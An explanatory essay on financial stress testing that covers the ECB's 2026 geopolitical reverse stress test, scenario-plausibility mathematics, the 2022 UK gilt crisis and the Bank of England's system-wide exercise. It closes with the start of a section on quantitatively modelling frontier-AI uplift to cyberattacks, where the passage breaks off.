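A supervisor who writes one scenario for every bank may pick the wrong one, as the Federal Reserve did in 2022 when it assumed falling interest rates. In 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, instead fixed the size of the loss and had each of 110 banks design a geopolitical scenario that would cause it.

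The loss was a fall of at least 300 basis points (three percentage points) in a bank's CET1 ratio, the capital measure that ordinary (forward) stress tests also use. The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) justifies this figure with data from past crises. Over the past 15 to 20 years, in years when a national banking sector in the EU lost capital, the median fall was about 225 to 250 basis points. The ECB set its target somewhat higher, and about a fifth of the banks chose a fall larger than the ECB required.

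This is a milder starting point than insolvency, which reverse stress tests usually use. A bank that falls from 15% to 12% is still far above the 4.5% minimum, so the banks were working out what would cause them serious losses short of failure.

The ECB didn't let banks assume any government support beyond what governments had already approved. In 2020, state loan guarantees and wage subsidies kept many borrowers afloat through a very deep recession, so a bank that counted on similar help would need a far worse recession to lose three points. Banks could, however, assume that central banks would change interest rates.

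Each bank could name up to five trigger events, so it could combine several events instead of relying on one large shock. It also had to say whether the damage would come through financial markets, the wider economy, or threats to safety and security such as war and cyberattacks. The ECB wanted the scenario that mattered most to each bank, even if others were more likely, and banks didn't have to estimate the scenario's probability.

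### What the banks came up with

The most common triggers were military conflicts, disrupted supplies (including energy), sanctions, a loss of economic confidence, political instability and cyberattacks. About a quarter of the banks named a Middle East conflict, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Others chose an escalation of the war in Ukraine, a breakdown in trade between China and the US, or tension over Taiwan.

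These stories led to a small number of economic outcomes, mostly recession or stagflation (a weak economy with high inflation), and interest rates could rise or fall in either. Banks lost capital mainly because borrowers defaulted or because they earned less interest on their loans and other assets. A factory that cannot repay its loan costs the bank the same whether a blockade or a tariff stopped its exports. But the trigger did affect which borrowers got into trouble. Military conflicts were especially bad for farms, hotels and restaurants, and cyberattacks for manufacturing and transport.

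Cyberattacks were also the most common answer when the ECB asked about disruption to the banks' own operations. They were listed by 86 banks, 57 of which ranked them first. The next most common answer, the failure of an outside service provider, came from 44 banks. The ECB excluded operational risks from the 300-point target, so these counts show how many banks worry about cyberattacks but reveal little about how much capital an attack would cost. Several of the 24 banks that didn't list cyberattacks had instead assumed an attack on outside infrastructure and counted the resulting loan defaults.

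Many submissions were weakest on liquidity, a bank's ability to repay depositors and lenders when they want their money back. The liquidity coverage ratio compares a bank's cash and easily sold assets with the money it might have to pay out in 30 days of stress, and the minimum is 100%. In the banks' scenarios, the median ratio fell from 186% to 163%. Several banks projected no meaningful liquidity strain even as they lost three percentage points of capital. The ECB objected that capital losses and liquidity strain have occurred together in past crises. Dexia and Silicon Valley Bank both ran out of willing lenders or depositors while their reported capital ratios still looked healthy.

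### A safe bank or an insensitive model

Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to lose the same three percentage points. The ECB pointed out that an implausibly extreme scenario may mean the bank's business is low-risk, or that its model reacts too little to shocks.

Suppose a bank's model assumes that each 1% fall in GDP takes 0.3 percentage points off its CET1 ratio. The bank then needs a 10% fall in GDP to reach the target of a 3-point drop in the ratio. If its loans really are that safe, the extreme scenario is reassuring. But if each 1% fall would actually take off 0.75 points, a 4% fall would be enough, and euro area GDP fell by slightly more than that in 2009.

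A forward test could hide this mistake. Given a 4% fall in GDP, the model would show a loss of only 1.2 points, and the bank would look resilient. In the reverse test, the same flaw shows up as an absurdly severe scenario, but this doesn't settle which explanation is right. To find out, a supervisor could feed a past recession into the model and compare its output with the bank's actual losses, or compare the bank with others that hold similar loans.

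### Searching for the most plausible scenario

To call a scenario too extreme, someone has to measure how far it is from normal conditions. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, use the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

In this formula, x lists the value of each risk factor in the scenario, such as GDP or an exchange rate, and μ lists their averages. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of each factor's variance (σ²) and of how strongly each pair moves together. With one factor, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several, it also depends on whether the factors move together as they usually do.

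For example, a scenario might have two factors, a rise in unemployment and a fall in house prices, each measured in standard deviations, with a correlation of 0.8. If both get worse by 2 standard deviations, the distance is 2.11. If unemployment gets worse by 2 while house prices improve by 2, the distance is 6.32, although each factor has moved just as far.

Breuer and colleagues fix the distance and search for the largest loss within it. A reverse stress test fixes the loss and searches for the nearest scenario that causes it. Glasserman, Kang and Kang (2013), in *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood*, give the answer for the simplest case, in which the factors follow a normal distribution and the loss is a weighted sum of them. If the averages are zero and a lists the loss per unit of each factor, the loss is a·x. The most plausible scenario that reaches a loss of L, and its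 distance, are:

x* = LΣa / (aᵀΣa)

d(x*) = L / √(aᵀΣa)

With two factors, scenarios at the same distance from the average form an ellipse around it, and scenarios with a loss of exactly L form a straight line. If the ellipse grows until it just touches the line, the point of contact is x*. At that point Σ⁻¹x* is proportional to a, so x* is a multiple of Σa, and setting the loss equal to L determines which multiple.

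For example, suppose both factors have a variance of 1, each unit of either costs the bank €1 billion, and the target is a loss of €4 billion. Then a = (1, 1) and L = 4. With a correlation of ρ, Σa is (1 + ρ, 1 + ρ) and aᵀΣa is 2 + 2ρ, so x* is (2, 2) whatever the correlation. The distance, however, changes:

| Correlation ρ | Most plausible scenario | Distance | Chance of losing €4 billion or more |
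|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (2, 2) | 4.00 | about 0.003% |
| 0 | (2, 2) | 2.83 | about 0.2% |
| 0.5 | (2, 2) | 2.31 | about 1.0% |
| 0.8 | (2, 2) | 2.11 | about 1.8% |

The loss is more than seven times as likely with a correlation of 0.8 as with a correlation of 0, but a bank that looked only at the scenario would not see this difference.

The quantity √(aᵀΣa) is the standard deviation of the bank's loss. The distance is therefore the number of standard deviations in a loss of L, which the normal-distribution method for value at risk already uses. In this simple case, the search adds the combination of events that would most plausibly cause the loss, but it doesn't improve the estimate of how likely the loss is.

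The same mathematics helps when a scenario specifies only some of the factors. If a supervisor makes unemployment worse by 3 and leaves house prices at their average, the distance is 5 when the correlation is 0.8. If house prices instead fall by 2.4, the expected fall given the rise in unemployment, the distance is 3. Breuer and colleagues show that, for the normal distribution and a wider family related to it, setting the unspecified factors to their expected values given the specified ones always produces the most plausible scenario.

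### What a hand-picked scenario can miss

Breuer and colleagues tried their method on a bank that lends €1 million to 100 borrowers, either in euros or in Swiss francs, and expects a yearly profit of about €16,000. They first picked a scenario by hand, a 3% fall in GDP, which had a distance of 5.42. Then they searched for the worst scenario at the same distance. For borrowers with a B+ credit rating, the expected profits were:

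| Loans in | Normal conditions | GDP falls 3% | Worst scenario at the same distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euros | €16,000 | €14,249 | €13,291 |
| Swiss francs | €16,001 | €15,950 | −€98,101 |

In the recession, the franc loans look safer than the euro loans, but in the worst scenario they lose almost 10% of the money lent, more than the 8% that the bank holds against them as capital. The danger is a rise in the franc, because borrowers who earn euros then owe more than they can repay.

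In the worst scenario within a distance of 4, the exchange rate moving alone would cause 65.3% of the loss, while GDP and interest rates, each moving alone, would cause less than 1% in total. The remaining third appears only when the factors move at the same time, so adding up separate tests of each factor would miss it.

The result also depends on how far the search goes. For safer borrowers, rated BBB+, the worst scenario within a distance of 4 is a weaker franc, which slightly reduces the bank's interest income in euros and leaves a profit of €13,859. Within a distance of 6, the worst scenario is a much stronger franc and a loss of €135,203. A bank that stopped at 4 would have prepared for the exchange rate to move in the wrong direction. (The formula above could never show such a reversal. When the loss is a simple weighted sum, the worst direction is the same at every distance.)

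The stronger franc turned out to be a realistic worry. In the scenario at a distance of 6, one euro buys 1.19 francs. The actual rate was about 1.5 when the paper came out in September 2009 and fell below 1.2 in the summer of 2011, though that took almost two years and the scenario covered only one year.

### Where the distances come from

A computer search removes the need to pick scenarios by hand, but someone still has to estimate Σ and choose the shape of the distribution, and the same example shows how badly that can go. On a bell curve, GDP would fall 5.42 standard deviations below its average about once in 34 million years, yet euro area GDP fell by more than 4% in 2009. On the fat-tailed curve used earlier for trading losses, a fall of 5.42 standard deviations would happen about once in 780 years, so the distance alone is a poor guide to how often to expect one.

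Grundke and Pliszka (2013), in *Empirical implementation of a quantitative reverse stress test for defaultable fixed-income instruments*, ran into this problem when they built a reverse stress test for a debt portfolio. They used yearly US data from 1983 to 2010 on interest rates, GDP and share prices. One standard test did not reject a normal distribution for any of the factors, but another rejected it for GDP, share prices and one of the two interest-rate factors. They concluded that reverse stress tests carry considerable model and estimation risk and need many checks.

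Correlations are also hard to estimate from so few years. With 28 yearly observations and an estimated correlation of 0.5, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.74. In the two-factor example, the chance of losing €4 billion could therefore be from 0.4% to 1.6%. Errors in σ matter even more. If the factors are uncorrelated and both are twice as volatile as the bank thinks, the chance rises from 0.2% to about 8%, but the most plausible scenario is still (2, 2).

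The number of factors can also distort the search. Some earlier methods looked for the worst loss inside a region that should contain 95% of all outcomes. Breuer and colleagues describe two risk managers with the same bond portfolio, one of whom divides interest rates into finer maturity bands and so has 310 factors instead of 150. The 95% region extends to a distance of 13.4 with 150 factors and 18.8 with 310, so the second manager finds a maximum loss 1.4 times as large. Fixing the distance instead solves this problem but makes the distance harder to interpret. With 150 factors, an ordinary outcome has a distance of about 12 because many small deviations add up.

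Glasserman and colleagues avoid choosing a full distribution. They average the market movements on past days when the portfolio would have lost at least L. If tails are fat, this average is more extreme than the most likely scenario, so they shrink it, by 14% to 20% for typical market data. But the method needs past losses of at least L. Without them, the analyst has to extrapolate, and a bank whose records contain no crisis can't learn much this way.

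### Searching thousands of scenarios

Another approach is to simulate thousands of possible futures and sort them by the damage they do. Aikman, Angotti and Budnik (2024), in *Stress testing with multiple scenarios*, did this with a model of the 19 euro area economies and about 90 banks. The model starts at the end of 2022, combines shocks drawn at random from the historical record, and follows each combination for five years. It includes some feedback, since banks that run short of capital lend less, which weakens the economy further.

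Once the simulations are done, a reverse stress test is just a matter of picking out the futures with bad endings. The results for the banking system as a whole, which started with a CET1 ratio of 15.2%, were:

| Horizon | Chance that the ratio is below 10% | Ratio at the edge of the worst 1% | Typical damaging scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2% | 11.8% | Inflation jumps, interest rates rise, bonds and shares fall |
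| 3 years | 2.8% | 7.2% | Recession with low inflation |
| 5 years | 9% | −3.2% | Longer recession |

The five-year figures probably overstate the danger because the banks in the model cannot issue new shares, however long the trouble lasts.

Supervisory tests usually assume a recession lasting two or three years, as in the middle row. They could easily miss the combination in the first row, which is much like the one that hurt Silicon Valley Bank. The search deserves only some credit for finding it, since the model starts at the end of 2022 and its historical shocks probably included the inflation of the previous two years.

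The simulations also show roughly how severe the ECB's 2026 target was. In this model, the chance that the whole system's ratio would be at least three points lower was between 1% and 5% after one year and between 5% and 10% after three. Those figures describe the system in late 2022, and a single bank can lose three points more easily than the whole system can. A three-point fall may also not reach the most dangerous range. Aikman and colleagues found that mild slowdowns barely affect the ratio while it is between 11% and 13%, but that past a certain point a slightly worse economy does much more damage. Their study is an ECB working paper and doesn't represent the ECB's official views.

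In *Reverse stress testing*, Baes and Schaanning (2023) used an algorithm to search for shocks that force banks to sell assets and cause the greatest losses to other banks, even when every bank responds as well as it can. They ran it on data from the 2016 European stress test and produced 10,000 worst-case scenarios, which they sorted into twelve families, each concentrated in particular countries. The scenarios varied widely but tended to hit the same banks.

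If that holds generally, supervisors can worry less about a scenario's exact story and more about whether it is severe enough for the weakest banks. The variety of the ECB's 110 scenarios would also matter less than it seems to. But all 10,000 scenarios used the same data on what banks owned and the same model of how losses spread, so some agreement among the results was likely. A bank with safe assets could come through all of them unharmed and still fail if nervous depositors withdrew their money.

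### Good stories seem more likely

Most of the banks' geopolitical scenarios have no useful statistical record, so a distance formula can't measure how plausible they are. For example, there have been too few closures of the Strait of Hormuz to estimate how they correlate with house prices in Spain. The ECB (2026) said in its announcement that it had asked for plausible scenarios, and people have to judge the plausibility of events like these.

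In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported a systematic error in such judgements. In 1982 they gave questions to 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the US and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations.

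The second chance can't be higher than the first, because every future with an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension. For any events A and B:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the combination seem more probable. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

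Their best-known example is Linda, a fictional philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. When they asked students to rank statements about her, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

Critics such as Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many people take "probable" in the Linda question to mean something like "plausible", and so aren't making a mathematical mistake. This is a reasonable defence of the students, but it applies less well to the forecasters in Istanbul, who gave numerical estimates. It also shouldn't reassure a supervisor who uses plausibility to decide which scenarios deserve attention. The wording of the question does matter, however. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, about a health survey, 65% of people made the error when they estimated percentages,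 but only 25% did when they estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description.

Judging a scenario with five triggers by feel is therefore a little risky, because each extra event may make the story more convincing while making it less likely. Rebonato's method of judging each link in the chain separately guards against this.

A bank can also remove one trigger at a time and recalculate the loss. If its capital ratio still falls by three points without the cyberattack, the cyberattack makes the scenario more vivid but isn't needed to reach the target. The scenario is then like a non-minimal cut set in a fault tree, and the bank should report the version without the cyberattack. The bank still needs enough detail to estimate the damage, such as which exports stop, because that affects which borrowers default.

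### Everyone planning the same rescue

The ECB also had banks say what they would do if their scenario came true. Many gave the same answers:

| Planned action | Share of banks |
|---|---|
| Suspend or cut dividends | 59% |
| Reduce or stop new business | 50% |
| Tighten lending standards | 47% |
| Sell portfolios or other assets | 40% |
| Raise new capital | 22% |

Banks that estimated the effect of their plans expected to recover a material share of the lost capital. The ECB considered most of the planned actions reasonable for a single bank but warned that some would work less well if many banks tried them at once.

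This problem affects dividend cuts least, because a bank keeps the money whatever its rivals do, although the cut may alarm investors. It affects asset sales more. A bank might plan to sell €10 billion of loans at 95 cents on the euro, at a loss of €500 million. But if 40% of the banks in the test are selling, there are 44 sellers, many of them offering similar loans to the same few buyers. If that pushed the price down to 80 cents, the loss would be €2 billion, and the sale might leave the bank weaker than before.

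Cutting back on lending can also backfire. It protects one bank's capital, but if half the banks do it, sound companies may be unable to renew their loans and may default, including on loans from other banks. The recession then becomes deeper than any of the banks had assumed. Each bank worked out its scenario and rescue plan separately, so none of the 110 calculations includes what the other 109 banks would do.

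## The 2022 gilt crisis and the Bank of England's system-wide test

Britain had recently experienced the kind of simultaneous selling that the ECB feared among banks. In September 2022, pension funds that had borrowed to buy UK government bonds, known as gilts, all needed cash within a few days. They sold gilts, which pushed prices down and left them needing more cash, until the Bank of England began buying gilts. The Bank later asked roughly 50 financial firms what each would do in another market shock, and combined their answers.

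### Borrowing to buy gilts

Defined benefit pension schemes promise their members a set income in retirement. When long-term interest rates fall, a scheme needs more money today to keep that promise. Long-term gilts rise in value when rates fall, so a scheme that holds enough of them is protected. Many schemes couldn't afford enough gilts and also wanted shares for their higher returns, so they bought gilts with borrowed money, a strategy called liability-driven investment (LDI).

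An LDI fund can borrow through repo, in which it sells gilts to a bank for cash and agrees to buy them back later. The gilts act as collateral, which the bank keeps if the fund doesn't pay. If gilts lose value, the bank asks for more collateral, and the fund has to sell gilts or ask its pension schemes for money.

Jon Cunliffe (2022), then the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, explained in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee that higher interest rates could leave a pension scheme better off overall, because the value of the pensions it owed fell by more than the value of its investments. But a scheme can't use that gain as collateral with a bank.

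### From the mini-budget to the rescue

On Friday 23 September, the government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. The yield on long-term gilts, which rises when their price falls, went up by 0.3 percentage points that day, and LDI managers first told the Bank they were worried. On Monday, the 30-year yield rose by another 0.5 points. Managers warned that they would have to sell gilts if conditions kept getting worse. Taken at face value, their warnings implied extra sales of at least £50 billion, in a market that traded about £12 billion a day.

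Yields fell on Tuesday morning, then rose 0.67 percentage points by evening. Several managers told the Bank that some of their funds would probably owe more than they owned and would have to start winding up the next day. The banks that had lent to the funds would then have sold the gilts they held as collateral. Cunliffe called the likely result a "self-reinforcing spiral".

Late on Wednesday morning, the Bank announced that it would buy up to £5 billion of long-term gilts every weekday until 14 October. The 30-year yield fell by more than a percentage point that day. In its first six auctions, the Bank bought only £3.7 billion. It expanded the scheme on 10 and 11 October and bought about £19 billion in all. The purchases gave the LDI funds time to raise money from their pension schemes, and by 18 October the Bank considered them able to withstand further jumps in yields, as Pensions Expert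 reported.

### A move larger than anyone had tested

The 30-year yield rose by 1.6 percentage points in a few days. It rose by more than 0.35 points on two separate days; the largest daily rise since 2000 had previously been 0.29 points. In 2018 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors systemic risk, had checked whether large pension schemes could meet collateral calls after a sudden rise of up to 1 point. According to Cunliffe, other tests and firms' own risk management also considered rises of no more than 1 point.

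How much the extra 0.6 points mattered depended on how much a fund had borrowed. If its gilts have a duration of 20 years, a 1-point rise costs it about 20% of their value and a 1.6-point rise about 32%. Leverage here is the value of the gilts divided by the fund's own capital:

| Leverage | Own capital per £100 of gilts | Left after a 1-point rise | Left after a 1.6-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
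| 2 | £50 | £30 | £18 |
| 3 | £33 | £13 | £1 |
| 4 | £25 | £5 | −£7 |

A fund with leverage of 4 would have passed the test but failed in the crisis. The 2018 assessment also looked at the schemes that used derivatives most, whereas the problems in 2022 were worst in pooled funds, which manage money for many smaller schemes and couldn't collect new capital from all of them in time.

Cunliffe defended the tests by pointing out that yields had moved far more than ever before. But the funds' own sales caused some of that move, and a test that takes the price change as given leaves out this effect. Yields fell after the Bank said it would buy gilts, which suggests that forced selling, and fear of it, accounted for much of the rise. However, the same announcement postponed the Bank's own gilt sales, which investors had been expecting, and this may also have lowered yields.

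### When the price falls stop

Suppose LDI funds hold £100 billion of gilts, half of them bought with borrowed money, and want to keep that ratio. Bad news then lowers gilt prices by 4%. The gilts are worth £96 billion and the debt is still £50 billion, so the funds' own capital has shrunk to £46 billion, which supports only £92 billion of gilts. They sell £4 billion. If every £1 billion of sales lowers the price by 0.5%, prices drop another 2%, the funds have to sell about £2 billion more, and so on:

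4% + 2% + 1% + 0.5% + … = 8%

More generally, let G be the gilts the funds hold in billions of pounds, n their leverage, and k the fraction by which £1 billion of sales lowers the price. A price fall of s forces them to sell about G × (n − 1) × s, which causes a further fall of r × s, where:

r = k × G × (n − 1)

If r is less than 1, the falls shrink and add up to s/(1 − r). If r is 1 or more, each fall is at least as large as the one before, and the series doesn't converge. With £100 billion of gilts and a first fall of 4%:

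| Leverage | Price fall per £1 billion sold | r | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5% | 0.25 | 5.3% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 8% |
| 2.5 | 0.5% | 0.75 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 1 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.2% | 1.2 | no limit |

(The formula ignores the fact that the funds own fewer gilts after each sale. Allowing for this brings the 8% down to just under 7.5%. It also means that a series with no limit on paper ends when the funds run out of gilts or capital.)

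Near r = 1, a small error in any input changes the answer completely. The hardest input to estimate is k, because it depends on how much other investors are willing to buy that day. In September 2022 some LDI funds tried to sell gilts and couldn't. The Bank's offer to buy brought k down, probably before the Bank had bought much, because a dealer who can sell to the Bank tomorrow is more willing to buy from a pension fund today.

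Lower leverage also reduces r. Regulators now expect LDI funds to hold enough collateral to withstand a rise in yields of about 2.5 percentage points. By the duration rule, that would limit a fund holding only gilts with a 20-year duration to leverage of about 2. New money from pension schemes also breaks the loop, because a fund that receives it doesn't have to sell gilts. However, the schemes may sell other assets to raise that money.

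### Asking about 50 firms at the same time

No fund can work out r from its own accounts, because it doesn't know what the others will sell. In June 2023, the Bank launched its system-wide exploratory scenario, which tried to find out by asking firms across the financial system. The participants were banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade and collect collateral from both. In its final report, the Bank of England (2024) estimated that they covered more than 90% of the leveraged LDI market and over 60% of gilt trading.

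In the scenario, a geopolitical crisis hits markets over ten working days. Gilt yields rise by 1.15 percentage points, slightly less than in 2022, and the extra yield that investors demand on sterling corporate bonds rises by 1.3 percentage points, about as much as in the Covid panic of March 2020. Real crises had produced each of these moves, but the Bank combined them. A medium-sized hedge fund also defaults, which gives lenders a reason to distrust their other clients.

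The exercise had two rounds:

1. Each firm modelled its losses day by day and told the Bank what it would do. Firms also estimated how much collateral they would have to pay each other. The Bank compared the answers, corrected discrepancies, added everything up and scaled the totals to include firms that had not taken part.
2. The Bank made the scenario worse to reflect what the firms had said they would do, with a larger fall in corporate bond prices and tighter repo lending, and asked them to reconsider. It also asked how their answers would change under other conditions.

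The first round measures the loop's first wave of forced sales, and the second shows whether another price fall sets off more. Two rounds capture the first two price falls, which make up 75% of the total if r is 0.5 but only 19% if r is 0.9.

### Gilts held up, corporate bonds didn't

Investment funds, pension schemes and insurers faced collateral calls of £94 billion. They met most of these calls with gilts and other securities they already held, so they didn't need to sell much straight away. LDI funds then asked their pension schemes for £16.5 billion to rebuild their buffers.

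Gilt sales in the test totalled about £4.7 billion, compared with the £38 billion that LDI and pension funds sold in the first three weeks of the 2022 crisis. Buyers, mostly banks, absorbed nearly all of the sales. This is good evidence that the larger buffers help, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the scenario was shorter and its rise in yields slightly smaller. The pension liabilities that schemes hedged through LDI had also shrunk, from about £1.4 trillion at the end of 2021 to £600 billion two years later.

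The gilt market also had little spare capacity. The sales used up 70% of the amount that banks, as dealers, were willing to buy without widening their bid-ask spreads. Another £0.5 billion of sales in the longest gilts would have used up the rest. If banks had found it much harder to hedge the gilts they bought, the same sales would have been 130% of what they were willing to buy.

Pension schemes raised much of the £16.5 billion by selling corporate bonds, directly or through funds, and insurers and banks were selling them too. Banks were willing to hold only about £4 billion of the bonds, and five banks accounted for 85% of that. About £3 billion of sell orders went unfilled. The LDI reforms had made forced gilt sales less likely, but some of the selling pressure had moved to the smaller corporate bond market.

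When the Bank lowered corporate bond prices further in the second round, the unmet orders fell to about £2 billion, mainly because some insurers and pension schemes bought at the lower price. The lower price led few firms to sell more, so the Bank found no sign of a spiral like the one in 2022. But prices still did not fall far enough for every seller to find a buyer. Many investors who might have bought at a discount said they would need weeks or months to get approval, raise the money or study the companies.

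### Plans that depended on someone else

Firms' answers conflicted most clearly over repo. More than half of the fund managers counted on borrowing more through repo to meet at least some urgent needs. The banks' answers implied that over a third of those managers had at least one fund that every bank in the exercise would have refused. Banks had enough cash to lend, but after the hedge fund's default most didn't want to lend more to clients that might also default.

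The funds' and banks' plans were each reasonable on their own. A fund that had always been able to borrow against gilts, the safest sterling collateral, had little reason to expect a bank to refuse, and banks are supposed to be careful after a default. In this scenario, most funds needed little extra repo and could use cash instead. If they had started with smaller buffers, some would have had to sell assets quickly.

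Firms and clearing houses also disagreed about initial margin, the deposit that clearing houses require against future losses. The median clearing member (a firm, usually a bank, that deals directly with a clearing house) expected an increase nine times as large as the clearing house did. Firms had assumed that deposits would rise by the same proportion as in recent crises. But the clearing houses' models already included those crises, so a similar shock would raise deposits by less. Overestimating the increase was the safer mistake, but a firm using the same method could easily underestimate it after a few calm years, when the crises had dropped out of the clearing houses' data.

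These conflicts are the most useful result of the exercise because they exist whether or not the scenario ever happens. If a fund's emergency plan relies on a loan that no bank intends to make, the fund needs to change it, even if such a crisis is expected only once in 200 years.

### What the firms' answers can't settle

The amounts estimated in the test are much less reliable than the conflicts it found. Firms had time to think about their answers and knew that regulators would read them, while LDI managers in 2022 had to decide within hours. The Bank acknowledged that banks might be more cautious about buying bonds in a real crisis than they had said. If banks had been willing to buy 30% fewer gilts than they said, the sales would have reached that limit, and banks would have wanted a wider gap between their buying and selling prices before taking more.

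The exercise also ran one main scenario, with variations, over a period too short for companies to start defaulting on their bank loans. The sample leaned towards large firms, although the worst problems in 2022 were in funds that served small pension schemes. The results don't give a probability of the corporate bond market seizing up, and the Bank didn't claim that they did.

The test's reassuring result for gilts was also out of date within about a year, because it was based on firms' positions on 31 October 2023 and some of those changed quickly. Hedge funds were then lending more cash in the gilt repo market than they borrowed. By November 2024 they were borrowing about £50 billion more than they lent. The Bank estimated that if banks cut repo lending to hedge funds by 10% during a similar shock, the funds might sell up to £5 billion of gilts, which alone would more than double the sales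 in the exercise. City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on leveraged hedge fund bond bets* put their borrowing at about £100 billion in November 2025, the most since the Bank began tracking it in 2017. By the same arithmetic, a 10% cut could then have led to sales of up to £10 billion.

### A slower test for private markets

In December 2025 the Bank of England launched a second exercise, on private markets, where funds buy or lend to companies without going through a stock exchange or public bond market. In a letter to Baroness Noakes, a member of the House of Lords, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said the Bank was running the exercise because these markets had grown a great deal over two decades and had never been through a severe recession at their current size.

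The scenario, which the Bank sent to participants in June 2026, covers five years and centres on a severe global recession. *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario: publication of the stress scenario*, a Bank of England notice, describes it as a tail outcome about as severe as those in the Bank's other stress tests. A multi-year scenario suits private markets because private loans and companies rarely change hands. Their owners may not face a collateral call within days, but they can run into trouble when loans come due and nobody will renew them.

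The Bank will again run two rounds and plans to publish its findings in early 2027. It will have less evidence for checking firms' answers than it did with gilts, when it could compare them with what similar firms had done in 2020 and 2022.

### Are several problems more likely to strike together?

On 30 September 2026, the Financial Policy Committee warned that several weaknesses in the financial system had become more likely to cause trouble at the same time. The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns* lists the Committee's main concerns as AI companies' high share prices, the renewed conflict in the Middle East and risky government debt. The Committee had given similar warnings in March and July, and in November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) again said that recent events "heighten the risk that multiple vulnerabilities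 crystallise simultaneously".

The best argument for the claim is that the weaknesses share causes. The conflict has raised energy prices, which push up inflation and interest rates. Higher rates make it harder for governments, companies and households to pay their debts, and they also tend to lower share prices. As in the three-safeguards example, a shared cause can raise the joint risk a lot while each separate risk barely changes. Suppose there are three weaknesses, each with a 5% chance of causing trouble in a normal year and a 20% chance in a bad one, independently once the kind of year is known. If the chance of a bad year rises from 10% to 20%:

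| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A given weakness causes trouble | 6.5% | 8% |
| All three do | about 1 in 1,100 | about 1 in 590 |

The joint risk nearly doubles, while each separate risk rises by less than a quarter. The Committee could therefore be right even if no single indicator looked alarming. These figures are invented, and there are too few crises on record to estimate real ones.

Market behaviour in 2026 gave mixed support. When AI shares fell sharply in July, investors who had borrowed to buy them sold and made the fall worse, but it didn't spread to core markets. Hedge funds cutting their borrowing also seem to have pushed up French government bond yields in the autumn, with little effect on gilts. The Bank reported in November that the gilt and repo markets were working well and that hedge funds' net repo borrowing had fallen somewhat since July, although their leverage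 was still high. So there is good evidence that borrowing makes price falls worse within a market, but much less evidence that a fall in one market is now more likely to spread to others. A severe shock could still spread even though these moderate ones didn't, because r can pass 1 when dealers stop buying.

The Bank's twice-yearly survey of financial firms, in which a record number named AI as a risk, adds little evidence because it records what respondents worry about, and many of them will have read the Bank's earlier warnings.

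The Committee said the risk had risen without giving a number, which is probably as much as the evidence allows. But without a number, the claim is almost impossible to prove wrong, because neither a calm period nor several things going wrong at once would show whether the risk was higher than the year before.

The warning also had little immediate effect on bank capital. NDTV Profit's *AI Debt, Iran Conflict Can Deepen Financial Market Risks, BoE Warns* reports that the Committee left its countercyclical buffer, an extra capital requirement that it can raise or lower as risks change, at 2%. It also stood by a July proposal to relax a limit on banks' leverage, because it thought planned reforms of the gilt market were a better way to deal with borrowing there. These decisions are consistent with the warning if banks already have enough capital for several shocks at once, as the Committee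 believes. It said it could tighten banks' leverage requirements by 0.25 percentage points if the risks shifted, but readers can't infer from "more likely" how much worse the odds would have to get before it did.

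## Frontier AI and cyberattacks: putting numbers on harm

The Bank of England could warn that several weaknesses had become more likely to cause problems at the same time without saying how likely. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now calls on companies that build the most advanced models to go further, by modelling how their systems could cause large-scale harm and estimating the risk. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. It calls for "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, and Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on what they are.

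Developers have mostly relied on capability thresholds instead. A company tests whether its model can do something dangerous, such as finding flaws in software, and adds safeguards if the score is high enough. But the score doesn't measure how much harm would follow, which also depends on who uses the model, whom they attack and how well the victims defend themselves.

Cyberattacks are a sensible place to start estimating the harm itself. They are common, so there are at least some records of how often they succeed and what they cost.

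### Four numbers that multiply

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a six-step method developed at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. For any one type of attack, they calculate:

Expected yearly damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They estimate these numbers once for a world where AI gives attackers no real help, and again for attackers with full access to an AI of a given ability. For example, with invented numbers:

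| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attacks per group each year | 20 | 22 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 7% |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $550,000 |
| Expected yearly damage | $50 million | about $102 million |

The damage doubles even though no single input rises by more than 40%. A developer who checked only whether AI makes each attack more likely to succeed would miss about half of the effect.

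An attacker has to get through several stages, so the chance of success is the product of each stage's chance of working, given that the earlier ones have worked, as in Rebonato's chains of causes. If five stages each work 55% of the time, the attack succeeds about 5% of the time. Raising each stage to 59% raises that to about 7%. But if four stages are nearly certain and the other works only 5% of the time, AI makes little difference unless it helps with that one.

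### Following a ransomware attack through the model

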